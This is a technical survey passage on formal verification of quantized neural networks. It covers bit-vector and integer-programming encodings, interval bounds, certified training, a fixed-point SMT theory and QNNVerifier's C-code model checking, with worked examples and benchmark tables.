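The reported speed-up of three orders of magnitude comes partly from changing the SAT solver. On MNIST, switching from Lingeling to CaDiCaL cut the median time from 8,803 to 2,798 seconds, a factor of about three. The simplifications then cut it to 5 seconds, a further factor of about 560.

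These medians exclude runs that timed out, so they cover different sets of images. Lingeling's median covers 63 images, all with ε = 1, while the median for the simplified formulas covers 318, many with a larger ε. The speed-up on images that both methods solved is therefore probably greater than the medians suggest. The number of solved instances is the safer comparison, and on MNIST it rose from 115 to 318 with the same SAT solver.

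There is also some doubt about the size of the network. Zhang and colleagues, who reused the two published networks, list both as 784-64-10, without the second hidden layer. They reran the tool of Henzinger and colleagues with a limit of two hours per instance, both on the published MNIST network and on a 6-bit 784-64-32-10 network that they had trained themselves:

| Share of instances solved | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 4 |
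|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MNIST results | 100% | 94.9% | 74.0% | 55.7% |
| Rerun on the published network | 100% | 93.9% | 72.9% | 54.6% |
| Rerun on the new 784-64-32-10 network | 42% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The rerun on the published network almost reproduces the original results, so the original results probably come from a network with one hidden layer. The comparison with the baseline is unaffected if both methods ran on the same network, but the simplifications may not be enough for a network with two hidden layers, even at 6 bits.

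### Which simplification helps

Henzinger and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with one technique switched off at a time:

| Configuration | Solved, of 391 | Total time on solved instances |
|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 318 | 7.9 hours |
| Without product reuse | 316 | 7.7 hours |
| Without minimum widths | 315 | 5.1 hours |
| Without clamp simplification | 88 | 83.2 hours |
| Without interval analysis | 107 | 126.0 hours |

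Almost all of the gain comes from simplifying the clamps. When the bounds show in advance which case of a clamp applies, the solver does not have to guess low bits to find the sign of a long sum.

The total time was 2.8 hours lower without minimum widths, but the full method solved three more instances. If these took just under an hour each, they account for the whole difference, so the lower total does not show that narrow variables slow the solver down.

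The configurations in the last two rows solved fewer instances than the baseline, which solved 115 with the same SAT solver. Without interval analysis, a tool cannot simplify clamps or reduce widths, so only product reuse is left. This configuration solved 107 instances. Product reuse and minimum widths together, without clamp simplification, solved only 88. On their own, these two techniques seem to hinder solving more than they help, although both make the circuit smaller.

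Henzinger and colleagues suggest an explanation. Boolector tries local search before bit-blasting, and the extra dependencies that both techniques create between variables may make that search less effective. This can be only part of the reason, because local search does not help with the many robust images. The dependencies may also hinder the SAT solver, but the experiment did not test this.

### Tighter bounds

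Later verifiers for quantized networks also compute bounds first, but several replace the bit-vector formula with an integer linear program, a set of linear inequalities over integer variables. Zhang and colleagues' tool, QVIP, introduces a 0-or-1 variable for every value a neuron can output. In the two-neuron example with ε = 4, interval analysis reduces these variables from 64 to 9 for the first neuron and from 64 to 19 for the second. As ε grows, the intervals widen and fewer variables are eliminated.

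*Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses polyhedra instead of plain intervals, which preserves linear relations between neurons. It treats rounding as an error of at most 0.5 and expresses the clamp with two ReLUs, so that Marabou, an existing verifier for real-valued networks, can compute the bounds.

The sum of y₁ and y₂ shows why the relations help. For ε = 1 no clamp applies, so apart from rounding the sum is

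(9x₁ − 20x₂ + 24x₁ + 17x₂) / 16 = (33x₁ − 3x₂) / 16

Most of the effect of x₂ cancels. For x₁ from 9 to 11 and x₂ from 1 to 3, the expression lies between 18 and 22.5. The two roundings together can raise it by at most 1 or lower it by less than 1. Since the sum is an integer, it lies between 18 and 23, which is the exact range. Plain intervals gave 16 to 25.

Huang and colleagues measured how much such bounds help an integer-programming solver. They quantized MNIST networks with PyTorch and checked 100 images per setting, with a limit of 300 seconds each. The table gives the number of timeouts without and with the bounds:

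| Network | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 100 neurons | 0 → 0 | 7 → 7 | 31 → 36 | 57 → 60 |
| Two hidden layers of 256 neurons | 67 → 11 | 99 → 62 | 99 → 99 | 99 → 99 |
| One convolutional layer with 4 channels | 94 → 0 | 84 → 5 | 70 → 11 | 46 → 11 |

The bounds helped most for small changes to the image. For large changes they became too wide to prove much, and on the smallest network the time spent computing them caused a few more timeouts. A gradient-based attack search helped more with large changes, because many of the images were no longer robust.

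These bounds do not depend on the solver, so a bit-vector encoding could also use them to simplify its clamps and reduce its bit widths. Given the ablation results, resolving more clamps before solving would probably help most.

### Training networks for tight bounds

The tightness of the intervals also depends on the weights. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) reports that plain interval bounds fail to certify networks from ordinary training. The alternative is to include tight bounds in the training objective. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent leading methods for training certifiably robust networks are based on interval bounds.

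Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, adapted this approach to integer layers. They describe each interval by its centre and its radius, the distance from the centre to either end. A layer multiplies the centres by its weights and the radii by the magnitudes of its weights. For s₁ with ε = 4, the inputs have centres 10 and 3 and radii 4 and 3, which gives:

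- centre: 9 × 10 − 20 × 3 + 8 = 38
- radius: 9 × 4 + 20 × 3 = 96

The interval runs from 38 − 96 = −58 to 38 + 96 = 134, as before. Both steps are ordinary matrix multiplications, so they run efficiently on a graphics processor.

The network is provably robust at an input if the lower bound of the correct output exceeds the upper bound of every other output. Training penalizes each wrong class by the amount its upper bound exceeds the correct class's lower bound. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would make the gradients zero too, so Lechner and colleagues treat the slope as 1 when computing them. They also raise ε gradually from 0 to 4 during training.

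Their verifier needs no SMT solver. If the bounds fail to prove robustness, it searches for an attack. If it finds none, it splits the widest input interval in two and repeats both steps on each half. There are finitely many integer inputs, and for a single input the bounds equal the network's actual outputs, so the method is complete. (Ties need a separate rule, because the test requires the correct output to be strictly larger.)

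Lechner and colleagues trained 8-bit convolutional networks and allowed 20 seconds per image. The table shows the share of test images that the networks classified correctly, and the share for which the verifier also proved robustness:

| | Correct | Proved, ε = 1 | Proved, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |

They cite 53% on MNIST and 36% on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 4 for the bit-vector method of Henzinger and colleagues. Both the networks and the verifiers differed, and most of the improvement seems to come from the training. Without splitting, the bounds and an attack search left 3.51% of MNIST images and 19.23% of Fashion-MNIST images undecided at ε = 4. Splitting reduced these shares only to 3.47% and 18.51%.

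The approach broke down on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Lechner and colleagues varied the weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small:

| Weight decay | Correct | Proved, ε = 1 | Proved, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 0.00005 | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| 0.00001 | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

Larger networks were also accurate but not provably robust, even on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Lechner and colleagues traced the problem to the clamp, which keeps intervals from growing without limit during verification but interferes with training. During training, the bounds of many inner neurons reached the ends of the 8-bit range, although the neurons' actual values did not. Beyond those ends the clamp is flat, so the gradient is zero and training can no longer tighten the bounds. Lechner and colleagues suggest choosing each layer's quantization range to fit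 the bounds, not only the values that occur in the data.

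## An SMT theory of fixed-point arithmetic

A QF_BV formula does not record where a number's binary point is. In the neuron from the SMT-LIB example, the sum s has two fractional bits and the bias has one, so the formula has to shift s before adding the bias. A user who forgets the shift gets no warning, because QF_BV allows the addition of any two bit-vectors of equal width. *An SMT theory of fixed-point arithmetic* (Baranowski, He and colleagues, 2020) proposed a theory that makes the binary point part of a number's type.

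Verification tools for fixed-point programs already existed, but each defined the arithmetic in its own way. The solver UppSAT, for example, added infinities and ignored rounding modes, while a method by Anta and colleagues for checking controllers did not formalize rounding or overflow. These differences made it hard to compare tools or reuse their code. The new theory was modeled on the SMT theory of floating-point numbers, which Brain, Tinelli and colleagues set out in full in *An Automatable Formal Semantics for IEEE-754 Floating-Point Arithmetic*. Faster solving methods and shared benchmarks had followed its publication, and Baranowski and colleagues hoped for the same with fixed-point numbers.

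### Sorts and operations

SMT-LIB calls a type a sort. The theory has a signed sort, `(_ SFXP tb fb)`, and an unsigned one, `(_ UFXP tb fb)`, where tb is the total number of bits and fb the number of fractional bits. Signed numbers run from −2^(tb−1) / 2^fb to (2^(tb−1) − 1) / 2^fb, and unsigned ones from 0 to (2^tb − 1) / 2^fb:

| Sort | Range | Step |
|---|---|---|
| `(_ SFXP 8 4)` | −8 to 7.9375 | 0.0625 |
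| `(_ UFXP 8 4)` | 0 to 15.9375 | 0.0625 |
| `(_ UFXP 3 2)` | 0 to 1.75 | 0.25 |

A constant consists of a bit pattern and a number of fractional bits. For example, `((_ sfxp 4) #b00011000)` is 24 / 16 = 1.5.

The theory requires tb to be at least fb, which rules out some useful formats. If all the weights of a layer lie between −0.06 and 0.06, an 8-bit word with 11 fractional bits covers that range in steps of 1/2048. The theory has no such sort, so the user would need a word of at least 11 bits.

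There are two rounding modes, `roundUp` (towards plus infinity) and `roundDown` (towards minus infinity), and two overflow modes, `saturation` and `wrapAround`. Each operation takes only the modes it needs:

| Operation | Rounding mode | Overflow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | no | no |
| Addition, subtraction | no | yes |
| Multiplication, division | yes | yes |
| Conversion to another fixed-point sort | yes | yes |
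| Conversion from a real number | yes | yes |
| Conversion to a real number | no | no |

Addition needs no rounding because the sum of two multiples of 1/2^fb is another multiple of 1/2^fb. The operands and result of an arithmetic operation must all have the same sort, so adding the bias to the unshifted sum s would be a type error, which a tool can report before solving.

The modes are values with their own sorts, so a formula can set them conditionally or leave them unspecified. To round towards zero, it can use "if-then-else" to select `roundUp` for negative numbers and `roundDown` otherwise. If a chip's manual doesn't give the rounding direction, the user can declare the rounding mode as an unknown. An "unsatisfiable" result then proves the property for both directions.

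### Rounding before overflow

Baranowski and colleagues define the operations on rational numbers, without reference to bits. Two helper functions do most of the work. The function rnd takes a rounding mode and a real number and returns the next multiple of 1/2^fb above or below it, or the number itself if it is already such a multiple. The function ovf takes an overflow mode and brings the rounded number into the range of the sort. With saturation it returns the nearer end of the range, and with wrap-around it adds or subtracts a multiple of 2^(tb−fb), for which there is always exactly one suitable choice. With om for the overflow mode and rm for the rounding mode, this gives:

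sum: ovf(om, x + y)

product: ovf(om, rnd(rm, x × y))

To show why rounding has to come first, the paper uses an unsigned 3-bit number with two fractional bits, rounding up and wrap-around. It gives the starting number as 7.5, but the results it reports fit 7.5 steps of 1/4, or 1.875. (The number 7.5 itself is a multiple of 1/4 and wraps to 1.5 in either order.) For 1.875, the two orders give:

| Order | After the first step | After the second step |
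|---|---|---|
| Wrap, then round up | 1.875 | 2 |
| Round up, then wrap | 2 | 0 |

The largest number in this format is 1.75. If wrapping comes first, it leaves 1.875 unchanged because 1.875 is less than 2, and rounding then produces 2, which the format cannot represent. In the correct order, rounding gives 2 and wrapping turns it into 0, as a three-bit machine would.

The problem arises only with wrap-around. Under saturation, a number above 1.75 becomes 1.75 whether the machine rounds before or after saturating, and a number within the range stays within the range when rounded.

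Division by zero can return any value, but equal numerators must give equal results under the same modes. This hardly matters for the networks here, which divide only by constants.

### Translation to bit-vectors and to reals

Baranowski and colleagues wrote two decision procedures, both of which translate a fixed-point formula into a theory that existing solvers support. The first uses bit-vectors. A number becomes a word of tb bits, a comparison becomes the corresponding bit-vector comparison, and a multiplication becomes an integer multiplication followed by a shift. The second procedure uses real numbers and follows the definitions above almost literally. For 1.3125 × 0.75 in `(_ SFXP 8 4)`, rounded down, the steps are:

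| Step | Bit-vectors | Reals |
|---|---|---|
| Operands | 21 and 12 | 1.3125 and 0.75 |
| Product | 252 | 0.984375 |
| Rounding | 252 / 16 = 15.75, so 15 | 16 × 0.984375 = 15.75, so 15 |
| Result | 15 | 15 / 16 = 0.9375 |

The procedures differ most on overflow. The product 5 × 3 = 15 is too large for this sort, whose maximum is 7.9375. In bit-vectors, the calculation is 80 × 48 / 16 = 240, or 11110000 in binary. Wrap-around keeps these eight bits, which are −16 as a signed integer and so represent −16 / 16 = −1. The translation only has to extract the low bits, which takes almost no work. Saturation requires comparing the result with the ends of the range.

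Saturation is easier to encode over the reals than wrap-around, because it needs only a choice between three linear expressions. Wrap-around requires the remainder after division by 16, which is not a linear operation. Rounding is also computationally demanding in this translation, because it converts a real number into an integer.

Baranowski and colleagues implemented both procedures as rewriting classes in pySMT, a Python library that works with many solvers. To look for mistakes, they generated random formulas and compared the two procedures' answers.

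### The benchmark

No collection of fixed-point problems existed, so "An SMT theory of fixed-point arithmetic" creates one from the floating-point problems of the SMT solver competition. It keeps the 218 that use only basic arithmetic and translates each into four versions, one for each combination of rounding and overflow modes, which gives 872 problems. Each 32-bit floating-point number becomes a 32-bit fixed-point number with 16 fractional bits.

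The translated problems are not equivalent to the originals. The largest number in the new format is just below 32,768, whereas a 32-bit floating-point number can be as large as about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A constant of one million becomes almost 32,768 under saturation and 16,960 under wrap-around. The four versions of a problem can also have different answers. The benchmark therefore tests solvers on fixed-point formulas with realistic structure, but the answers do not apply to the original programs.

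Boolector, CVC4, MathSAT, Yices2 and Z3 ran on the bit-vector translation, and all but Boolector ran on the real-arithmetic translation. Each run was limited to 1,200 seconds and 8 GB of memory. No two solvers returned contradictory satisfiability results for the same formula, which is some evidence that both translations are correct.

The bit-vector translation did better overall, with fewer timeouts and crashes. Its performance was similar in all four configurations, while the translation to reals timed out more often with wrap-around than with saturation. Baranowski and colleagues attribute the additional timeouts to the nonlinear operations that wrap-around requires over the reals.

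The problems that only one solver could handle follow the same pattern. With wrap-around, solvers working on bit-vectors solved all but one of them, and Yices2 solved the other using reals. With saturation, Yices2 solved all of them, using both translations. Saturation is therefore easier for reals than wrap-around is, but these results don't show that reals always beat bit-vectors when numbers saturate.

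Most integer layers saturate their outputs and have accumulators wide enough never to wrap, so they resemble the case in which the real translation did relatively well. But the benchmark contains no networks, and the two case studies on networks used only bit-vectors, with Boolector as the solver.

### Two small networks

Both networks use the ReLU-7 activation function and signed 8-bit numbers with four fractional bits. The cap of 7 is stored as 7 × 16 = 112, below the maximum of 127. Baranowski and colleagues trained the networks with simulated rounding and used Giacobbe and colleagues' encoding of sums and activation functions.

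The first network balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. It has layers of 4, 8 and 1 neurons, and its inputs are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. In simulation it reached an average score of 500 points, the maximum.

To find out which inputs the network relies on, Baranowski and colleagues limited the two velocities and divided the possible positions and angles into a grid of 64 tiles. For each tile, they used the solver to check whether any input leads to a left push and whether any leads to a right push. If one query is unsatisfiable, the network always chooses the other action in that tile.

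The network's decision depended mainly on the pole's angle. Above one threshold it always pushed left, and below another it always pushed right. The thresholds were not symmetric, although the task is. The paper sets narrow limits on the velocities, −0.3 to 0.3 for the cart's velocity and −0.02 to 0.2 for the pole's angular velocity, though the second pair may contain a misprint. If the network receives these velocities without rescaling, steps of 1/16 leave nine possible values for the first and four for the second. With 256 positions and 256 angles, this makes 9 × 4 × 256 × 256 = 2,359,296 inputs, few enough for an ordinary program to run the network on all of them. The study therefore shows that the method works, but this network did not need an SMT solver.

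The second network has layers of 6, 16 and 1 neurons and predicts a student's mathematics score from personal data, including gender. In the training data, male students had higher average scores. Baranowski and colleagues measured the effect of gender with the two-copy formula of Giacobbe and colleagues, searching for the score gap of c points at which the formula becomes unsatisfiable.

For one hypothetical student, the predicted score is 11.5 points out of 100 lower if the student is female rather than male. Changing a student's gender always moves the score by less than 11.75 points. The student with the largest gap may be unlikely to exist in practice.

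Binary search over the 401 multiples of 0.25 from 0 to 100 finds the boundary in at most nine queries, because each query halves the range. Raising c from 0 in steps of 0.25 would take 47 steps to reach 11.75.

Exhaustive testing is much less practical here than for the cart. The five other features have up to 256 values each, which gives up to about 1.1 trillion combinations, and each combination requires running the network twice. But the two networks have only 13 and 23 neurons, including inputs, so results on them are weak evidence of how the method performs on larger networks.

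### Modelling a deployed layer

The theory requires operands and results to share a sort, which suits programs that store every intermediate result in the same format. Its multiplication rounds each product to the format of its operands, whereas integer layers usually round only the accumulated sum.

The neuron from the SMT-LIB example shows the difference. It uses 4-bit numbers with one fractional bit, and its weights are 1.5 and −0.5. If both inputs are 0.5, then before the activation function it computes:

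| Method | 1.5 × 0.5 | −0.5 × 0.5 | Sum with the bias of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact products | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Each product rounded down | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each product rounded up | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

The QF_BV formula gives 1. To get the same result in the fixed-point theory, the user converts the inputs and weights to a wider sort with two fractional bits, such as `(_ SFXP 9 2)`. Multiplication in this sort is exact, because the product of two numbers with one fractional bit has at most two. After adding the products and the bias, the user converts the sum back to `(_ SFXP 4 1)` with `roundDown` and `saturation`, so the computation rounds once, as it does on the device.

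The conversions add work to the bit-vector translation. For 1.5 × 0.5, the QF_BV script multiplies the stored integers 3 and 1 to get 3. In the wider sort, the same numbers become 6 and 2, and their product, 12, has to be shifted right by two places to give 3. A general multiplication of two 9-bit words also needs room for an 18-bit product, while the script needs only nine bits. A direct encoding avoids creating these extra bits, though a solver may simplify some of them away.

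Hardware can use several fixed-point formats in a single layer. *Feature-aware attention convolutional neural network for efficient pulmonary fibrosis classification from chest CT images* describes a network on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits. The network's input is unsigned with 15 fractional bits, and its first-layer weights are signed with 16. The 40-bit accumulator has 31 fractional bits, exactly enough for their products. In the theory, the user would convert both the input and the weight to `(_ SFXP 40 31)` before multiplying them.

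Some accumulators are narrower. *Quantization and Deployment of Deep Neural Networks on Microcontrollers* describes software that computes in a type twice as wide as the operands. For 8-bit operands this means 16 bits, which is too few to hold even the sum of two (−128) × (−128) products. The theory handles this case well because the user can select `wrapAround` for the additions and `saturation` for the final conversion.

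Rounding to nearest is a more serious omission. Baranowski and colleagues included only rounding up and down because these are common in practice, but LiteRT and PyTorch round to nearest. The floating-point theory of Brain and colleagues has five rounding modes, two of which round to nearest with different rules for ties. To round to nearest in the fixed-point theory, the user has to add half a step and then round down, as in the bit-vector encodings. This rounds ties up, and any other tie rule needs an extra case distinction.

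The floating-point theory also has an operation that computes xy + z and rounds only once. A fixed-point version would still round a long sum after adding each product, so it would not replace the accumulator.

The theory can also encode an arbitrary LiteRT scale, but this requires wider bit-vectors. The neuron that divides its accumulator by 225 does so by multiplying it by 1,221,679,586 / 2³⁸. Both operands must have the same sort, so the 32-bit accumulator also needs 38 fractional bits. This makes it 70 bits wide, while the product in LiteRT has 64 bits.

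### Adoption since 2020

SMT-LIB has not adopted the theory of fixed-point arithmetic. Its *Theories* page lists nine theories, including bit-vectors and floating-point numbers but not fixed-point numbers. According to SMT-LIB's *News* page, the floating-point theory joined the standard in 2014, and a theory of maps, which model higher-order functions, was added in February 2025. SMT-LIB waits to add a new logic until enough benchmarks are available. Baranowski and colleagues published their 872 problems, but all of them derive from the same 218.

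No major solver appears to accept the fixed-point sorts as input either. *Bitwuzla* (Niemetz and Preiner, 2023) lists bit-vectors, arrays, floating-point numbers and uninterpreted functions as the theories its solver supports. The *Tools* page of Centaur, the Stanford group that develops Bitwuzla, gives the same list. Native support is not essential, since a separate program can translate the formulas first, as the pySMT implementation does.

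The lack of a common hardware standard may be one reason for the slow uptake. Brain and colleagues point out that a theory of floating-point numbers would have been prohibitively complex before the IEEE-754 standard, because manufacturers used formats that differed in important ways. Nearly all later adopted the standard. Fixed-point hardware still varies in rounding and accumulator width, so a theory with two rounding modes and one format per operation covers only part of this variation.

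Users express fixed-point problems in the existing theories. For example, the SMT-LIB benchmark library contains a problem that the software company AdaCore generated in March 2020 with SPARK, its verification system for the programming language Ada. The problem concerns lemmas about Ada's built-in fixed-point types, but it is written in a logic of integers and real numbers.

Besides the pySMT code, there is a partial implementation in Knuckledragger, a proof assistant written in Python. In April 2025 the fixed-point module of its package, kdrag, cited the paper and defined a number format and a conversion to real numbers, but no arithmetic operations, rounding modes or overflow modes. In its format, a stored integer n has the value n × 2^e, where e can be any integer, so it allows the 8-bit word with 11 fractional bits that the original theory excludes.

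Papers on fixed-point networks cite the theory mostly as background. For example, *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) presents it as complementary to its own approach, which keeps a network's internal state away from values that could overflow. Sena and colleagues also cite the theory but define their arithmetic through C functions.

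## Verifying the network's C code with QNNVerifier

An engineer can also define a network's arithmetic by writing it as a program, without a special SMT theory. Sena and colleagues give the network's C code to the model checker ESBMC, which turns the code and its assertions into a formula and searches for an input that breaks an assertion. If the C code rounds each product down, the formula encodes the same rounding. Song, Manino and colleagues (2021) released the method as an open-source tool, *QNNVerifier*.

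Users can write properties in a familiar language, and the method can reuse techniques developed for checking ordinary software. However, its proofs apply to the C code, which QNNVerifier usually generates from a trained model. The device may run a different implementation, such as LiteRT's optimized kernels or a circuit on a chip. Sena and colleagues use C as an abstraction of all these implementations and cover only single-threaded code.

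### A small network as a C program

QNNVerifier accepts Keras, TensorFlow and ONNX models, networks in the NNet format (which allows only fully connected layers), and C code. Its work can be followed on the two-neuron network from the section on rounding:

f(x, y) = ReLU(2x − 3y) + ReLU(x + 4y)

The output must again be at least 2.7, but now for every x from 0.74 to 0.76 and every y from 0.49 to 0.51. The requirement holds over the real numbers, because f increases with both inputs in this region and its minimum is therefore f(0.74, 0.49) = 2.71.

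With six fractional bits, the network and its property look like this in C:

```
int main() {
  // any input in the region
  float x = nondet_float();
  float y = nondet_float();
  __ESBMC_assume(x >= 0.74 && x <= 0.76);
  __ESBMC_assume(y >= 0.49 && y <= 0.51);

  // inputs and weights in fixed point
  fxp_t X  = fxp_float_to_fxp(x), Y  = fxp_float_to_fxp(y);
  fxp_t w1 = fxp_float_to_fxp(2), w2 = fxp_float_to_fxp(-3);
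  fxp_t w3 = fxp_float_to_fxp(1), w4 = fxp_float_to_fxp(4);

  // two neurons with ReLU
  fxp_t a = fxp_add(fxp_mult(w1, X), fxp_mult(w2, Y));
  a = a < 0 ? 0 : a;
  fxp_t b = fxp_add(fxp_mult(w3, X), fxp_mult(w4, Y));
  b = b < 0 ? 0 : b;

  // 2.7 * 64 = 172.8, rounded up to 173
  fxp_t f = fxp_add(a, b);
  assert(f >= 173);
}
```

The function `nondet_float` returns an arbitrary number, so x and y stand for every possible input. `__ESBMC_assume` makes ESBMC ignore runs in which the condition is false, which restricts the search to the chosen region. `assert` specifies what must be true in the remaining runs. Both `__ESBMC_assume` and `assert` accept any condition that C can express, though Sena and colleagues note that box-shaped regions like this one tend to be faster to verify.

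The type `fxp_t` holds the stored integer, so 64 represents 1. The example assumes that `fxp_float_to_fxp` truncates, because only truncation explains the output that Sena and colleagues published for this network.

### Fixed-point functions from digital control

In the floating-point version of the program, the first neuron is `2*x - 3*y`. The fixed-point version replaces + and × with `fxp_add` and `fxp_mult`, which calculate in the format ⟨k, l⟩. Here k is the number of sign and integer bits, and l is the number of fractional bits.

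One setting fixes k and l for the whole network. `fxp_mult` returns a number in the same narrow format, so a neuron rounds every product, which a layer with a wide accumulator does not do.

Sena and colleagues took these functions from earlier work on digital controllers, programs that steer a machine by repeatedly reading measurements and computing a response. In *DSVerifier*, Ismail, Bessa and colleagues describe an ESBMC module for controllers and digital filters. The engineer supplies the coefficients and the number format. In one example, an induction motor controller has 4 integer bits, 10 fractional bits and inputs between −5 and 5. The module generates a C file with assumptions and assertions, which any C model checker with bit-vector support can verify. The module can check for overflow and for limit cycles, in which the output keeps oscillating although the input is zero.

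A controller runs indefinitely and uses its earlier outputs in later calculations. DSVerifier unrolls only a chosen number of steps, so it can miss violations that occur later. Ismail and colleagues therefore call most of its checks unsound unless the user adds a proof by induction. Feed-forward networks avoid this problem because they perform a fixed number of operations, so ESBMC can fully unroll every loop in their code.

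### Choosing enough integer bits

The format must have enough integer bits for the largest number in the computation. Sena and colleagues first scale all inputs to the range from 0 to 1. They then bound each neuron, either by adding up the magnitudes of its weights or by interval analysis.

In the small network, the weight magnitudes add up to 5 for each hidden neuron, so the output could reach 10, which requires five integer bits (−16 to just under 16). Interval analysis also uses the signs of the weights. For inputs from 0 to 1, it puts the first neuron between −3 and 2 and the second between 0 and 5. After ReLU their sum is at most 7, so four integer bits are enough. In two of Sena and colleagues' benchmarks, the largest magnitudes were 23.3 and 53.9, which require six and seven integer bits.

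Unscaled inputs can need many more integer bits. An aircraft example in *QNNVerifier* has an input between 0 and 60,760, which takes 17 integer bits including the sign. Because the whole network shares one format, every weight also has 17 integer bits, which leaves 15 bits of a 32-bit word for the fraction.

If the user chooses too few bits, ESBMC verifies a network whose results wrap around. With three integer bits, the small network's format covers values from −4 to just under 4. The weight 4 wraps to −4, so the second neuron computes x − 4y instead of x + 4y. That value is negative throughout the region, so ReLU turns it into 0 and the output never exceeds 0.05. ESBMC would correctly report that this program violates the property. The counterexample is real for a device that wraps in the same way, but a device that saturates would store the weight as 3.98 and compute almost the intended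 function.

DSVerifier detects such mistakes directly by asserting that every sum and product stays within range. The same assertions could go into a network's fixed-point functions, but they would sometimes be too strict, because wrap-around in a partial sum is harmless if the final sum is within range.

### From the program to an SMT query

ESBMC executes the program symbolically, which means that it follows the code with formulas in place of concrete values. It also converts the program to static single-assignment form, in which each variable receives a value only once. The C program assigns `a` twice, so this form has two variables, a₁ and a₂. Once ESBMC has expanded the function calls and inserted the weights, the network amounts to five equations:

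a₁ = 2X − 3Y

a₂ = ite(a₁ < 0, 0, a₁)

b₁ = X + 4Y

b₂ = ite(b₁ < 0, 0, b₁)

f₁ = a₂ + b₂

The formula joins these equations with the assumptions about the inputs and the negated assertion, f₁ < 173.

Before it calls the solver, ESBMC simplifies expressions and rearranges long sums into a balanced layout. It also uses slicing, which traces dependencies back from the variables in an assertion and removes equations that cannot affect it. Here f₁ depends on both neurons, so all five equations stay. If the assertion concerned only b₂, ESBMC would remove the equations for a₁, a₂ and f₁. Most neurons in a typical network influence the output, which limits the benefit of slicing.

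In an optional incremental mode, ESBMC calls the solver during symbolic execution to check whether a condition can be true. In the small network, b₁ < 0 is impossible, so b₂ equals b₁ and ESBMC can remove the second ReLU. The condition a₁ < 0 can be true or false, so the first ReLU stays. The solver can also reuse facts it learned in one query in later ones. Sena and colleagues illustrate the mode with a similar network whose two inputs are either 0 or 1. In that network, the neurons' ranges are enough to decide every assertion, so no final query is needed. But the extra solver calls take time, and the mode did not speed up their experiments.

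The inputs in the region convert to only four combinations of stored integers:

| X | Y | First neuron before ReLU | Second neuron | Output | Value | At least 173? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 31 | 1 | 171 | 172 | 2.6875 | no |
| 47 | 32 | −2 | 175 | 175 | 2.734 | yes |
| 48 | 31 | 3 | 172 | 175 | 2.734 | yes |
| 48 | 32 | 0 | 176 | 176 | 2.75 | yes |

The query is therefore satisfiable, and ESBMC translates the solution back into values of the program's variables, for instance x = 0.745 and y = 0.495. In real arithmetic, this input gives 2.73, which meets the requirement. The user can then retrain the network or change its number format.

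Sena and colleagues apply the same steps to a network that recognizes vowels in 5-by-5-pixel images. Its numbers have eight integer bits and eight fractional bits. The assumptions let every pixel in an image of the letter A change by up to 80 shades of grey, and the assertion requires the output for A to exceed the other four. The program omits the final softmax layer, which turns the outputs into probabilities but does not change their order. ESBMC found an altered image that the network misclassifies.

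### Ranges as assumptions

Interval analysis also helps to shorten the search. QNNVerifier runs Frama-C, an analysis tool for C programs, to compute a lower and an upper bound for each variable, and inserts the bounds into the program as further assumptions. (ESBMC has its own interval analysis, but it covers only integer variables.) For the second neuron, the inserted line would be:

```
__ESBMC_assume(b >= 171 && b <= 176);
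```

If the range is correct, this line excludes no run of the program and only saves the solver from deriving the bounds. A range that is too narrow excludes runs that can occur, along with any counterexamples among them. ESBMC does not check assumptions, so it would give no warning. If two assumptions contradict each other, they exclude every run, and ESBMC reports any assertion as proved.

Such an error can arise if the analysis runs on a different version of the program. Sena and colleagues insert the fixed-point functions before running Frama-C. Song and colleagues describe a QNNVerifier workflow that runs Frama-C in the third step and inserts the fixed-point functions in the fourth. Taken literally, this order can produce a false proof for the small network.

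In floating-point arithmetic, the second neuron, b, lies between 0.74 + 4 × 0.49 = 2.70 and 0.76 + 4 × 0.51 = 2.80. In the fixed-point program it can be as low as 171/64, or about 2.67, because truncation reduces both inputs. Assuming that b is at least 2.70 would exclude both rows of the table with Y = 31, including the only violation, so ESBMC would report the property as proved.

Users can check each range by first inserting it as an assertion. If ESBMC proves the assertion, they can safely assume the range when they check the next layer. To detect contradictory assumptions, they can add `assert(0)` at the end of the program. This assertion should fail. If ESBMC proves it instead, no run reaches the end.

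### Lookup tables for sigmoid and tanh

ReLU can be written as a single "if-then-else", but some networks use smooth activation functions. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−u)), rises from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from −1 to 1. Bit-vector logic has no exponential function, so Sena and colleagues replace these functions with lookup tables. Each table stores the function's values at evenly spaced sample points and returns the value at a sample point close to u.

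The number of samples needed depends on how steep the function is. Suppose that on an interval of length L the function g satisfies

|g(u) − g(v)| ≤ λ|u − v|

for all u and v. The number λ, called a Lipschitz constant, limits the slope. If the table has N samples, including both ends of the interval, its error is at most ε whenever

N ≥ 1 + Lλ / ε

The samples divide the interval into N − 1 gaps of length L / (N − 1). The table replaces u by a sample v at one end of the gap that contains u, so u and v are at most L / (N − 1) apart. The error is therefore at most λL / (N − 1). The condition on N rearranges to N − 1 ≥ Lλ / ε, so the error is at most ε.

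The sigmoid function is steepest at 0, where its slope is 0.25. Sena and colleagues tabulate it from −20 to 20 and allow an error of 0.01, which gives

N ≥ 1 + 40 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 1,001

Outside this interval, the table returns the value at the nearer end, with an error of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The slope of tanh reaches 1, so a tanh table with the same interval and error needs 4,001 samples.

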